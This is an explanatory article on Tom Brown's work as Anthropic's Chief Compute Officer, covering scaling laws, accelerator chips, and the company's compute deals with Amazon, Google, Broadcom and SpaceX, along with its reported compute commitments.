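# Tom Brown's role in Anthropic's compute strategy and cloud partnerships

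## What Tom Brown does at Anthropic, and why compute matters

Tom Brown is an engineer and one of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. As Chief Compute Officer, he is responsible for obtaining the computing power Anthropic uses to build and run Claude, and for getting it to work. He previously worked at OpenAI, where he led the engineering of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that owed much of its ability to its size.

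In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the filing to put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. These commitments are contracts to pay for future capacity, and the buyer often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, so Anthropic is counting on revenue or investment that it does not yet have. Most of the total seems to be recent, judging by The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Brown also shares control of the company, as one of seven founders who will jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters after the share sale.

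### Compute, chips and gigawatts

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI models. People measure it in arithmetic operations, chips, dollars or electrical power, depending on what they want to compare.

Training builds a model from data. The model reads text and predicts the next fragment of a word, and a program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in the direction that would have improved the prediction. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments, so training it took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It takes only about two operations per parameter per fragment, but the total grows with every customer, so a company with a popular product can run short of compute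 even when it isn't training a new model.

Both kinds of work run on accelerators, chips specialised for AI arithmetic. GPUs are the general-purpose kind, sold mainly by Nvidia and also by AMD. Google develops its own accelerator, the TPU, with Broadcom, and Amazon offers its own, Trainium, through its cloud division, AWS. Anthropic uses all three, partly because together they provide more capacity than any one alone.

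A cluster is a large number of accelerators networked so that they can work on one job. The industry usually measures the data centres that house clusters by the power they can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is one billion watts). This makes sense when electricity is the limiting resource, but it is a rough measure because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Anthropic said that Colossus 1, a data centre it rented in 2026, had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. That is about 1,400 watts per GPU, including its share of cooling and networking. At that rate, a gigawatt would supply about 730,000 GPUs.

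### The straight line

Companies spend this much because more compute reliably produces better models. The evidence is scaling laws, measured regularities by which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. The error L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the compute and α is a small constant, so the relation is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which Brown co-wrote, found an α of about 0.05. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 11%, so steady progress requires budgets that keep multiplying.

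In an interview of 19 August 2025, Y Combinator's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), Brown said the line convinced him to move all of his work into scaling (InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder* is a machine transcript). He said he was not a physicist and had never seen anything hold over 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Kaplan and colleagues reported that some of their trends held over more than seven, which is still a very wide range. Brown may have been rounding up from memory or thinking of later results. He also mentioned work by Danny Hernandez, then a researcher at OpenAI, on how quickly better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given result. The two effects multiply, so three times the compute, used twice as efficiently, does the work of six times the compute.

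A year later, Brown described the scaling work in a public conversation as a recipe for the mix of compute, data and model size that gives a certain level of intelligence (IANS, *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career*, 2026). He said the work moved his group's estimate for human-level AI from about 50 years to under 10, and that the confidence it gave them led to the founding of Anthropic.

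The error in guessing text falls predictably, but "intelligence" is a broader claim than that measurement supports. Nobody can tell from the curve which new abilities a given drop in error will bring. Brown told Y Combinator, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had surprised the company by how much it could do as a coding agent.

### From start-ups to GPT-3 to Anthropic

Brown came to this work after several start-ups. After MIT, in 2009, he became the first employee of Linked Language, his friends' start-up. He was later the first engineer at MoPub, a mobile advertising company, where he says he struggled as a programmer. He co-founded Solid Stage but left partway through Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator, because he still did not understand what the company was going to build. He then worked at Grouper, a dating service that sent two groups of three friends to meet in a bar, and left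 in 2014, burnt out.

By then, some friends had suggested to Brown that human-level AI might arrive within their lifetimes. Others thought the idea was weird and doubted he would be any good at it. He had a B minus in linear algebra, or possibly worse, and gave himself six months to study on his own with an online course, practice problems, two textbooks and a GPU that he rented or bought with start-up credits. When OpenAI launched, he wrote to Greg Brockman, one of its founders, whom he knew through Grouper, and offered to mop floors if that would help. Brockman replied that very few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems, in which many computers work as one.

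For his first nine months at OpenAI, Brown did no machine learning and helped turn the video game StarCraft into a test environment for AI. After a year there, he spent a year at Google Brain, then returned to OpenAI for the build-up to GPT-3. NeuronFeed's *Tom Brown*, an unsigned profile, lists him as the model's lead engineer and as first author of the paper that introduced it. OpenAI had trained the previous model, GPT-2, on TPUs and moved to GPUs for GPT-3. Brown attributed the switch partly to the better programming tools for GPUs, which let the team try things faster.

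In the first year after Anthropic's founding in 2021, Brown worked mainly on building the infrastructure for training a model and getting the compute to train it on. About 25 people from OpenAI joined within a few months, which gave him colleagues who already knew how to work together.

By the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had a version of Claude running in Slack. The founders were unsure whether launching it as a product would be good for the world, so they put off building the inference systems to serve it. Brown now regrets how long they hesitated, because Anthropic could not have handled the users even if the founders had wanted to launch.

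### The title and the team

It is unclear when Brown became Chief Compute Officer. He had the title by 13 July 2026, when Constantin (2026) used it in *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic*. He was already doing the work in August 2025, when his interviewers said that a big part of his job was owning all of Anthropic's compute infrastructure. NeuronFeed describes him as leading a team called Core Resources, with much the same responsibilities.

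Brown's job appears to overlap with that of Rahul Patil, whom Anthropic hired as Chief Technology Officer in 2025. Patil had held the equivalent post at the payments company Stripe. Anthropic announced that he would lead engineering "across product, compute, infrastructure, inference, data science, and security", but did not mention Brown or explain how the two jobs fit together. Most likely, Brown finds the computing capacity, negotiates for it and decides on the mix of chips, while Patil runs the engineers who turn it into a dependable service. This is a guess based on their titles and previous work, and the real division may be less clear. When Brown described Anthropic's use of several kinds of chip, he talked about how to divide up the performance engineers, who make software run fast on each one, and that sounds like part of Patil's job too.

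The compute team grew in 2026, adding people with business as well as hardware backgrounds. Tom Blomfield, who co-founded the British digital bank Monzo and the payments firm GoCardless, took leave from Y Combinator in July to work alongside Brown. Constantin explains the hire by arguing that compute has become as much a commercial problem as a technical one. Salek, a Google chip veteran, joined in August as part of what Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026) called a move into hardware. Sihao Huang also joined that year.

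Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* that Anthropic had also hired Meta's former leader of data centre construction and Microsoft's president of AI platform. Google's head of data centre design followed in October, according to *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026). It is unclear whether these three report to Brown, but their backgrounds suggest that Anthropic intends to help build data centres as well as rent them.

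### Threefold a year

In the August 2025 interview, Brown said humanity was on track for the largest infrastructure build-out of all time. He said spending on "AGI compute" was growing roughly threefold a year and at that rate would pass both the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project in 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Brown regarded the growth for 2026 as already locked in and 2027 as still a little open. If spending tripled every year, it would be 27 times higher after three years.

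The closest public comparison is the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Together they spent about $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, or 1.8 times as much. Three years of growth at that rate would multiply spending by a little under 6, far short of 27.

Brown could still be right, because the two figures measure different things. Capital spending covers all the durable assets these companies buy, including Amazon's warehouses and the servers behind ordinary cloud services. AGI compute, which Brown did not define, is only part of that spending and could grow much faster than the total. Suppose it made up $165 billion, or 40%, of the 2025 total. If it tripled to $495 billion while everything else stayed at $245 billion, the total would be $740 billion. So a tripling in 2026 fits the four companies' plans as long as AGI compute was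 no more than about 40% of their spending in 2025.

Spending on AGI compute can't keep tripling for long, however, so Brown's caution about 2027 looks well placed. In the same example, a second tripling in 2027 would take that spending alone to nearly $1.5 trillion, twice what the four companies planned to spend on everything in 2026.

The measure also leaves out every builder except these four, and it counts spending when a company builds a data centre, whereas a tenant such as Anthropic pays to use one over several years.

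Brown said that power supply, especially in the United States, would hold the build-out back. He said Anthropic wanted to build there, and that one of its biggest policy goals was to get the country to permit more data centres and make them easier to build. He supported using both renewables and nuclear power, and wished nuclear plants were easier to build.

### The shortage of early 2026 and the SpaceX deal

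Anthropic hit its own bottleneck within months. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that the company's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) passed $30 billion in spring 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Sales had more than tripled in a few months, while Brown had forecast that compute spending would triple in a year. Anthropic rationed access through aggressive caps on use and a shift towards charging customers by the amount they used, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

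On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. It expected to have the GPUs within the month. According to TechInformed, they are a mix of Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB200 models. Speed was surely the attraction, since the data centre was already built and full of chips. Musk said he could spare the capacity because SpaceX's AI arm had moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paying subscribers and dropped the tighter limits at peak hours. The first visible use of the new capacity was therefore inference. The companies later extended the deal to Colossus 2.

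SpaceX disclosed the price in its prospectus. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of that document, reports that it is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. The total comes to about $45 billion over roughly three years. If the payment covers only the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, it works out to about $5,700 per GPU per month, or nearly $8 an hour. The price per GPU is lower if the payment also covers chips at Colossus 2.

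The notice period matters more than the total, because at any moment either side can count on only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion. Anthropic can therefore leave cheaply if demand falls or better capacity becomes available. But a competitor could also take back a large block of Anthropic's GPUs in about three months, which is much less time than anyone needs to build a replacement.

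The evidence of Brown's part in the deal concerns Anthropic's relationship with Musk more than the contract terms. Earlier in 2026, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". After spending time with the company's people, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector" and that he was then content to lease them the site. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, credits Brown with calming relations between Anthropic and Musk, based on press reports. If that is right, Brown removed the main obstacle to the contract. It doesn't follow that he set the price or the notice period, and Ami Vora, the head of product, presented the deal at Anthropic's developer conference.

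Brown did similar work in Washington. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models that applied even to the company's own non-US employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on Fable around the start of July, according to *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026). Shultz, who draws on an October profile of Brown in the Wall Street Journal, describes him as Anthropic's back channel to a White House that was at odds with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. By 2 September IANS had reported a friendly public conversation between Brown and Lutnick in North Carolina, and *Lutnick* (Curi, 2026) quoted the secretary as saying Anthropic was "back on the right side". Shultz's account is second-hand and unfriendly, so it is better evidence that Brown handled the talks than of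 how much they achieved.

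## The Amazon partnership: Trainium chips and Project Rainier

Anthropic's partnership with Amazon is older and closer than its SpaceX lease, which provided chips already running in someone else's data centre. Amazon designs the Trainium chips, builds clusters of them for Anthropic and owns a large part of the company.

### How the arrangement works

Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays AWS for the computing capacity it uses to train and run Claude. AWS also sells Claude to its cloud customers, mainly through its Bedrock service, where more than 100,000 customers were using Claude by April 2026. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company collects the payment, takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

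Amazon's investments in Anthropic began in September 2023 and had reached $8 billion by December 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS details Project Rainier AI compute cluster* (2024). A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it would help Amazon improve the Trainium chips.

In April 2026 the companies signed a much larger agreement. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS and secured up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. The deal covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option on later generations, and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Amazon invested another $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more, saying only that this depended on "certain commercial milestones". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that the contracts attached to Anthropic's share-sale filing link this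 money to units of capacity, but that the numbers are redacted. Amazon's total investment had reached about $18 billion by the autumn, so it has probably paid about $5 billion of the $20 billion.

The amended filing gives firmer terms for Anthropic's commitment to Amazon. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 or pay Amazon the shortfall. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

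Amazon made much of its early investment through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares at a set price. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts those prices at about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its shares sold for $83. After the sale, Amazon held a 14.6% stake in non-voting shares, worth about $161 billion.

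Converting all its notes would raise Amazon's stake in Anthropic to 23.6%. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon can convert notes only while its stake is at or below 12%, a cap it chose not to waive for the share sale. It isn't clear how this cap fits with Amazon's 14.6% stake. Perhaps the cap restricts only conversion, and Amazon acquired some of its shares in other ways. Amazon seems able to lift the cap itself, so the cap reflects how much of Anthropic Amazon wants to own for now more than any limit Anthropic has imposed.

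### How Trainium works

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies large grids of numbers and adds up the results. An ordinary processor fetches numbers from memory, does a little arithmetic on them and writes the answer back, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Trainium uses a systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic units that each pass their result directly to the next, so the chip accesses memory less often.

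In a keynote at Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2024, Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at AWS, presented this as a different approach from the GPU's. *Think in Context* has an unofficial transcript. Nvidia has built dedicated matrix units into its data-centre GPUs since 2017, so the difference is smaller than he suggested.

A Trainium2 chip has a peak speed of about 1.3 petaflops, or 1,300 trillion operations a second. Sixteen chips make a server, with 1.5 terabytes of fast memory in total. Four servers make an UltraServer, whose 64 chips are connected by Amazon's NeuronLink and can read one another's memory directly. A slower network joins the UltraServers into a cluster, within and across data centres.

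Amazon needs these large servers because there is a limit to how many servers can train a model efficiently. Each server processes part of a batch of data, and all of them combine their results before starting the next batch. Batch size is limited, and DeSantis said that beyond a few thousand servers, each one gets so little data that it spends more time coordinating than computing. Using more chips then requires putting more of them in each server. Half a million chips would make about 31,000 ordinary Trainium2 servers but only about 7,800 UltraServers.

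DeSantis said a Trainium2 server had 25% more computing power than the largest AI server AWS then offered. But a Trainium2 server holds sixteen chips, while AWS's Nvidia servers hold eight GPUs, so each Trainium2 chip has only about 60% of the computing power of the Nvidia GPUs it competed with.

Trainium2 also has lower memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. The makers list about 2.9 terabytes a second for Trainium2, 3.35 for Nvidia's H100 and 4.8 for the H200. Relative to its arithmetic speed, though, Trainium2 has about a third more bandwidth than the H100 and slightly less than the H200.

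That ratio matters most for inference. To produce each new fragment of text, the chips have to read the whole model from memory but do little arithmetic with it. If a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, a 16-chip server could read it at most about 46 times a second, and an UltraServer about 185 times. This rate limits how fast any one user gets an answer. Real systems fall short of both figures, but many models use only some of their parameters for each fragment, so the chips have less to read.

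The case for Trainium therefore rests on price. Amazon (2024) claimed 30–40% better price performance than its H200 servers, which means the same work would cost 23–29% less. I would be wary of this number, but the direction is easy to believe because Amazon doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin on its own chips.

The size of the saving is harder to trust because Amazon sets the price of both kinds of server and didn't say which workload it measured. The rate Anthropic pays is private.

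### Writing software for the chip

Brown spoke during the same keynote. AWS's page for the recording lists him as co-founder and Chief Compute Officer, so he had the title by December 2024, before the July 2026 article that used it.

He said that good specifications weren't enough, because the systolic arrays sit idle whenever their inputs arrive late. Engineers have to order the work so that the arrays never wait, which he compared to packing pieces tightly in Tetris. A compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, does much of this but not perfectly, so Anthropic's engineers wrote the most important routines, called kernels, by hand in a low-level language that Amazon provides. They had been working on this with Amazon for over a year.

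According to Brown, a single optimisation could free enough compute to serve a million new customers. He didn't show the calculation, but a 1% saving in compute across half a million chips would free 5,000 of them.

Brown also praised Trainium for recording the timing of every instruction, which shows engineers exactly when an array stalled and why. He said that writing kernels for other AI chips was like playing Tetris blindfolded. The comparison was generous to Amazon, his host, because Nvidia also supplies tools that show where a kernel stalls. He presented a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that ran up to 60% faster on Trainium2 than the standard version. That figure doesn't isolate the chip's contribution, because the software had also changed.

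Amazon says that Anthropic's feedback from training Claude also shapes the next generation of chips, and that chip designers at Annapurna Labs, an Amazon subsidiary, talk to Anthropic's engineers almost daily. Amazon doesn't name a feature that came from Anthropic, so it's hard to judge how much influence Anthropic has.

Anthropic engineer Jonathan Gray helped present Trainium3 at re:Invent in 2025. Trainium3 UltraServers hold 144 chips and reach 360 petaflops, or 2.5 petaflops per chip, nearly twice Trainium2's figure. DEV Community, which summarised the talk, also reports that Trainium3 generates five times as much text per megawatt. If power limits the build-out, as Brown has argued, this gain in efficiency matters more than the gain in speed.

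### Project Rainier

Brown announced in his keynote appearance that the next generation of Claude would train on Project Rainier, a new Amazon cluster with hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips. The cluster spans several data centres in the United States, including a site in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Amazon had it running in under a year, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*. Amazon said at the time that Anthropic was already using it to build and run Claude, but did not name a specific model.

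Announcements and working chips are easy to confuse here, so the table separates them.

| Date | Announced | In use |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips in Rainier | Trainium2 servers running Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Late 2025 | More than 1 million Trainium2 chips for Claude by the end of the year | Nearly 500,000 in Rainier |
| April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts under the new agreement, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026 | More than 1 million Trainium2 chips |

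Rainier holds only some of the million chips. In April 2026 Amazon still put the cluster at nearly half a million, so Claude was probably using about as many Trainium2 chips elsewhere in AWS. Amazon has also described Rainier as "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, which can't be right, because half a million chips at 64 per server would fill fewer than 8,000.

Amazon's announcements give no power figure for Rainier. At the 1,400 watts per chip implied by Colossus 1, half a million chips would draw 700 megawatts. The true figure is probably lower, because each Trainium2 chip does less work than the Nvidia GPUs in Colossus 1.

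Half a million chips at 1.3 petaflops each have a combined peak of about 650 exaflops, or 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. This fits Brown's description of "hundreds of dense exaflops". The cluster could repeat GPT-3's training in about eight minutes at peak speed, or in about 20 minutes at 40% of its peak.

Brown said Rainier would have over five times the computing power of any cluster Anthropic had used before. That figure compares speed, and the total compute used to train a model also depends on how long training lasts and how much of the cluster it uses. If Anthropic trained a model with five times the compute, the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05 would predict an error about 8% lower.

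Brown's role in Rainier is clearest on the engineering side. He announced the cluster and explained in detail how Anthropic programs the chips. The April 2026 announcements quote Dario Amodei and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, but do not name who negotiated the contract.

### What $100 billion buys

Five gigawatts for ten years is 50 gigawatt-years, so $100 billion would come to $2 billion per gigawatt-year if all the capacity ran from the first day.

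The real price must be higher, because the capacity arrives in stages. If Anthropic had 1 gigawatt in the first year and gained another each year until it reached five, it would get 40 gigawatt-years at $2.5 billion each, or $2.75 billion each using the $110 billion minimum.

Even that looks far too cheap. At about 730,000 GPUs per gigawatt, $2.75 billion a year is roughly 43 cents per GPU-hour, while the SpaceX deal could imply nearly $8. Electricity alone, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $600 million per gigawatt-year, and the rest wouldn't come close to paying for the chips and buildings.

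The $100 billion and 5 gigawatt figures probably don't match because the first is the minimum Anthropic will spend and the second is the maximum capacity it has secured. If Anthropic takes close to the full capacity, it will probably pay Amazon several times the minimum.

### Whether the money goes in a circle

A common objection to deals like this is that the investor is paying itself. Amazon gives Anthropic $5 billion, Anthropic spends it at AWS, and AWS reports $5 billion of revenue. The growth then helps raise Anthropic's valuation, and Amazon records a profit on its shares.

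Amazon's accounts partly support the objection. It booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), mostly because a new funding round had raised the value of its holdings. These are paper gains, and their size is debatable. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Anthropic's minimum also makes up about 19% of AWS's backlog, the contracted work it has not yet delivered.

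The counterargument is that Anthropic's customers pay for the capacity, and Amodei gave rapidly growing demand as the reason for the April agreement. How far customers cover the bill has depended on the year. Zinner (2026) reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's computing costs were roughly double its sales in the first half of 2025. Investors must therefore have covered much of the bill. A year later those costs were 55% of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and took in $17.0 billion from customers, nearly as much as Amazon had invested in it over three years.

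About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, including Amazon's. The buyers are mostly other businesses spending their own money, so the revenue isn't circular.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The loss was five times its revenue, but most of it probably came from an increase in the value of the convertible notes Anthropic owed, which didn't require the company to spend cash.

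The circular story fits 2025 much better than 2026. The reply to it is weaker for capacity that Anthropic has ordered but not yet received. Anthropic's compute costs grew by 77% between the second and third quarters, while its revenue grew by 47%. Across all suppliers, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic has enough cash to get through a bad year, but after that it needs sales to keep growing quickly. If they don't, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose value just as Anthropic struggled to pay Amazon for computing.

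## Google's TPUs and the use of several kinds of chip

Anthropic's largest cloud contract is now with Google, although in April 2026 Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. Google rents out capacity on its TPUs, owns part of Anthropic and competes with Claude through its Gemini models.

### The Google and Broadcom agreements

Anthropic had used TPUs for several years before October 2025, when it announced a plan to use up to one million of them. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, the company valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. That capacity is consistent with the number of chips, since a million chips would need 1.4 gigawatts at Colossus 1's 1,400 watts per chip.

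On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a second agreement, with Google and Broadcom, for multiple gigawatts of next-generation TPUs from 2027. Most of the capacity will be in the United States. Both announcements quote Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, but don't mention Brown, so his part in these deals isn't public.

Zinner reports that Google also bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares in March 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request until December 2030. The additional money depends on revenue targets and on conditions in Anthropic's compute contracts, and Google can defer the payments tied to revenue. Anthropic could therefore lose access to the money when sales disappoint and it needs the money most. The agreement limits Google's stake to 14.99% unless Google waives the limit. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic projected that Google would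 hold 13.7%.

Broadcom leases TPU equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, according to Rijo. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. This is expensive, but it could help Anthropic get through a bad year.

### Why a model must be adapted to each chip

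A GPU contains many small processors, each with several groups of calculations in progress. When one group has to wait for data from memory, the processor switches to another. This makes GPUs flexible and lets them run even poorly organized programs fairly well.

A TPU has a few large systolic arrays, like Trainium's, and a compiler called XLA sets most of the timing before the program runs. The chip therefore uses less of its area and power for scheduling, but it performs well only if the work is regular and its size is known in advance. For example, recent TPUs multiply numbers in blocks of 256 by 256. A grid 300 numbers wide needs two blocks, or 512 columns, so 41% of the arithmetic is wasted on padding.

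The chips are also connected differently. Google links each TPU directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. In the Ironwood generation, one group can hold up to 9,216 chips. Nvidia uses switches to link much smaller groups of GPUs, commonly 8 or 72, and a slower network to join the groups. As a result, the best way to divide a model among chips on one system can be slow on the other.

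Engineers can copy a model's parameters from one kind of chip to another unchanged, but they have to rework the kernels of the program that uses them, how it is split among chips and how it handles rounding. AI chips often use 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer.

### Brown's case for several chips

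In an August 2025 interview with Y Combinator, Brown said that by using GPUs, TPUs and Trainium together, Anthropic can get more total capacity and run each job on the chip that suits it. He said the drawback is that this splits the performance engineers across the different chips.

The capacity argument is stronger. Within months of the interview, Anthropic was rationing access to Claude, and it would have had fewer sources of more computing capacity if Claude could run only on Nvidia's chips.

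Matching jobs to chips helps even when one chip is better at every job. Suppose chip A can do 10 units of training or 10 of inference in an hour, while chip B can do 5 of training or 9 of inference. With a hundred of each, using A for training and B for inference yields 1,000 units of training and 900 of inference an hour. Swapping them yields 500 and 1,000. The first arrangement therefore produces 500 more units of training and only 100 fewer of inference.

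The engineering cost also matters less as a company grows. Writing fast kernels for a new chip takes about as much work for ten thousand chips as for a million, but the savings grow with the number of chips. At Anthropic's rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, a 1% saving is worth nearly $400 million a year. That would pay for a lot of engineers, though finding enough people who can do the work is probably harder than paying them.

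Brown's own experience, however, suggests a drawback to using several kinds of chip. When OpenAI moved from TPUs to GPUs for GPT-3, he learned that reliable software lets researchers experiment quickly. If the software is unreliable and a result looks wrong, they first have to find out whether the idea failed or the compiler has a bug. Each additional platform adds more software that can fail in this way. A company can reduce this risk by running early experiments on one platform and moving only settled work to the others, though it isn't public whether Anthropic does this.

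### Faults that appear on one platform

A month after the interview, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering report on faults that had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. Two of the three faults occurred only on TPUs.

The exception was a routing error, in which Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer documents. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of the model's requests on Anthropic's own service, but the peak on Amazon's Bedrock was 0.18%.

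One of the TPU faults came from a misconfigured speed optimisation. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so someone writing in English might get Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The other shows how a fault can affect only one kind of chip. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the program picks from the most probable ones. Anthropic's code calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, different parts of the program could identify different fragments as the most probable.

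In a simplified example, the most probable fragment has a probability of 0.3012, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.3008. One operation finds the highest probability at 32 bits and sets the cut-off at 0.3012. The next compares the 16-bit values with that cut-off and wrongly excludes the most probable fragment, because its rounded value is too low.

Anthropic added a workaround for a problem of this kind in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the root cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed another bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable fragments. The method gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the errors could vanish when engineers turned on debugging tools. The fault came from the TPU compiler, so it didn't affect the same model running on GPUs or Trainium.

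Running several platforms limits how many users such a fault can reach, but it also makes the fault harder to notice. If TPUs handled a third of requests and a bug spoiled 3% of those, only 1% of all answers would be bad. Anthropic said its investigation was confused by a mixture of symptoms that appeared at different rates on different platforms. It eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

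Using several kinds of chip therefore splits the team, as Brown described, and also requires engineers to test every platform separately under real conditions. It still looks worthwhile, because these faults spoiled a minority of answers for a few weeks, whereas a shortage of compute limits what every customer can do.

### Assigning work to chips

Anthropic has built software that assigns work to chips across its cloud suppliers, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer". The software covers Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to the October filing as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic said the software took years of investment, keeps costs down and reduces its dependence on any one supplier.

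Anthropic also described its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to Rijo. "Fungible" means that any part can replace any other, which is only partly true of Anthropic's chips. A customer's request takes seconds or minutes, so the software can send it to any chip that already has a working version of the model. A large training run may need thousands of connected chips for weeks, and Anthropic would have to adapt the program before moving it to another kind of chip. Anthropic can probably shift inference quickly when a supplier has trouble, but not a training run.

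### How much Anthropic has committed

Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so journalists added up the parts and got different answers. Forlini added $417 billion of contracts to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031, which gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion.

Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which can't be right. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives a total of about $105 billion on that date, made up of $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet started. The $417 billion must include contracts from 2026.

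Forlini separately lists up to another $120.5 billion for SpaceX's capacity and $125.2 billion of lease payments for data centres. Adding both to the range gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which is probably close to how some of the press reached $800 billion. Mowshowitz used that figure, as did Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Herrera and Kahn (2026) counted $475 billion of cloud contracts, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included, in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

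Global Data Center Hub points out that the measures in the filing overlap, so adding them risked double counting. Anthropic then gave its own total in an amendment on 2 November, which listed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion in a second amendment on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

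| Total | Source | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | The Information | Deals signed over 11 months, estimated before the filing |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts and the later TPU capacity |
| Up to $750 billion | Herrera and Kahn | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Downing; Mowshowitz | Probably most of the parts in the October filing |
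| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Anthropic's own total on 10 November |

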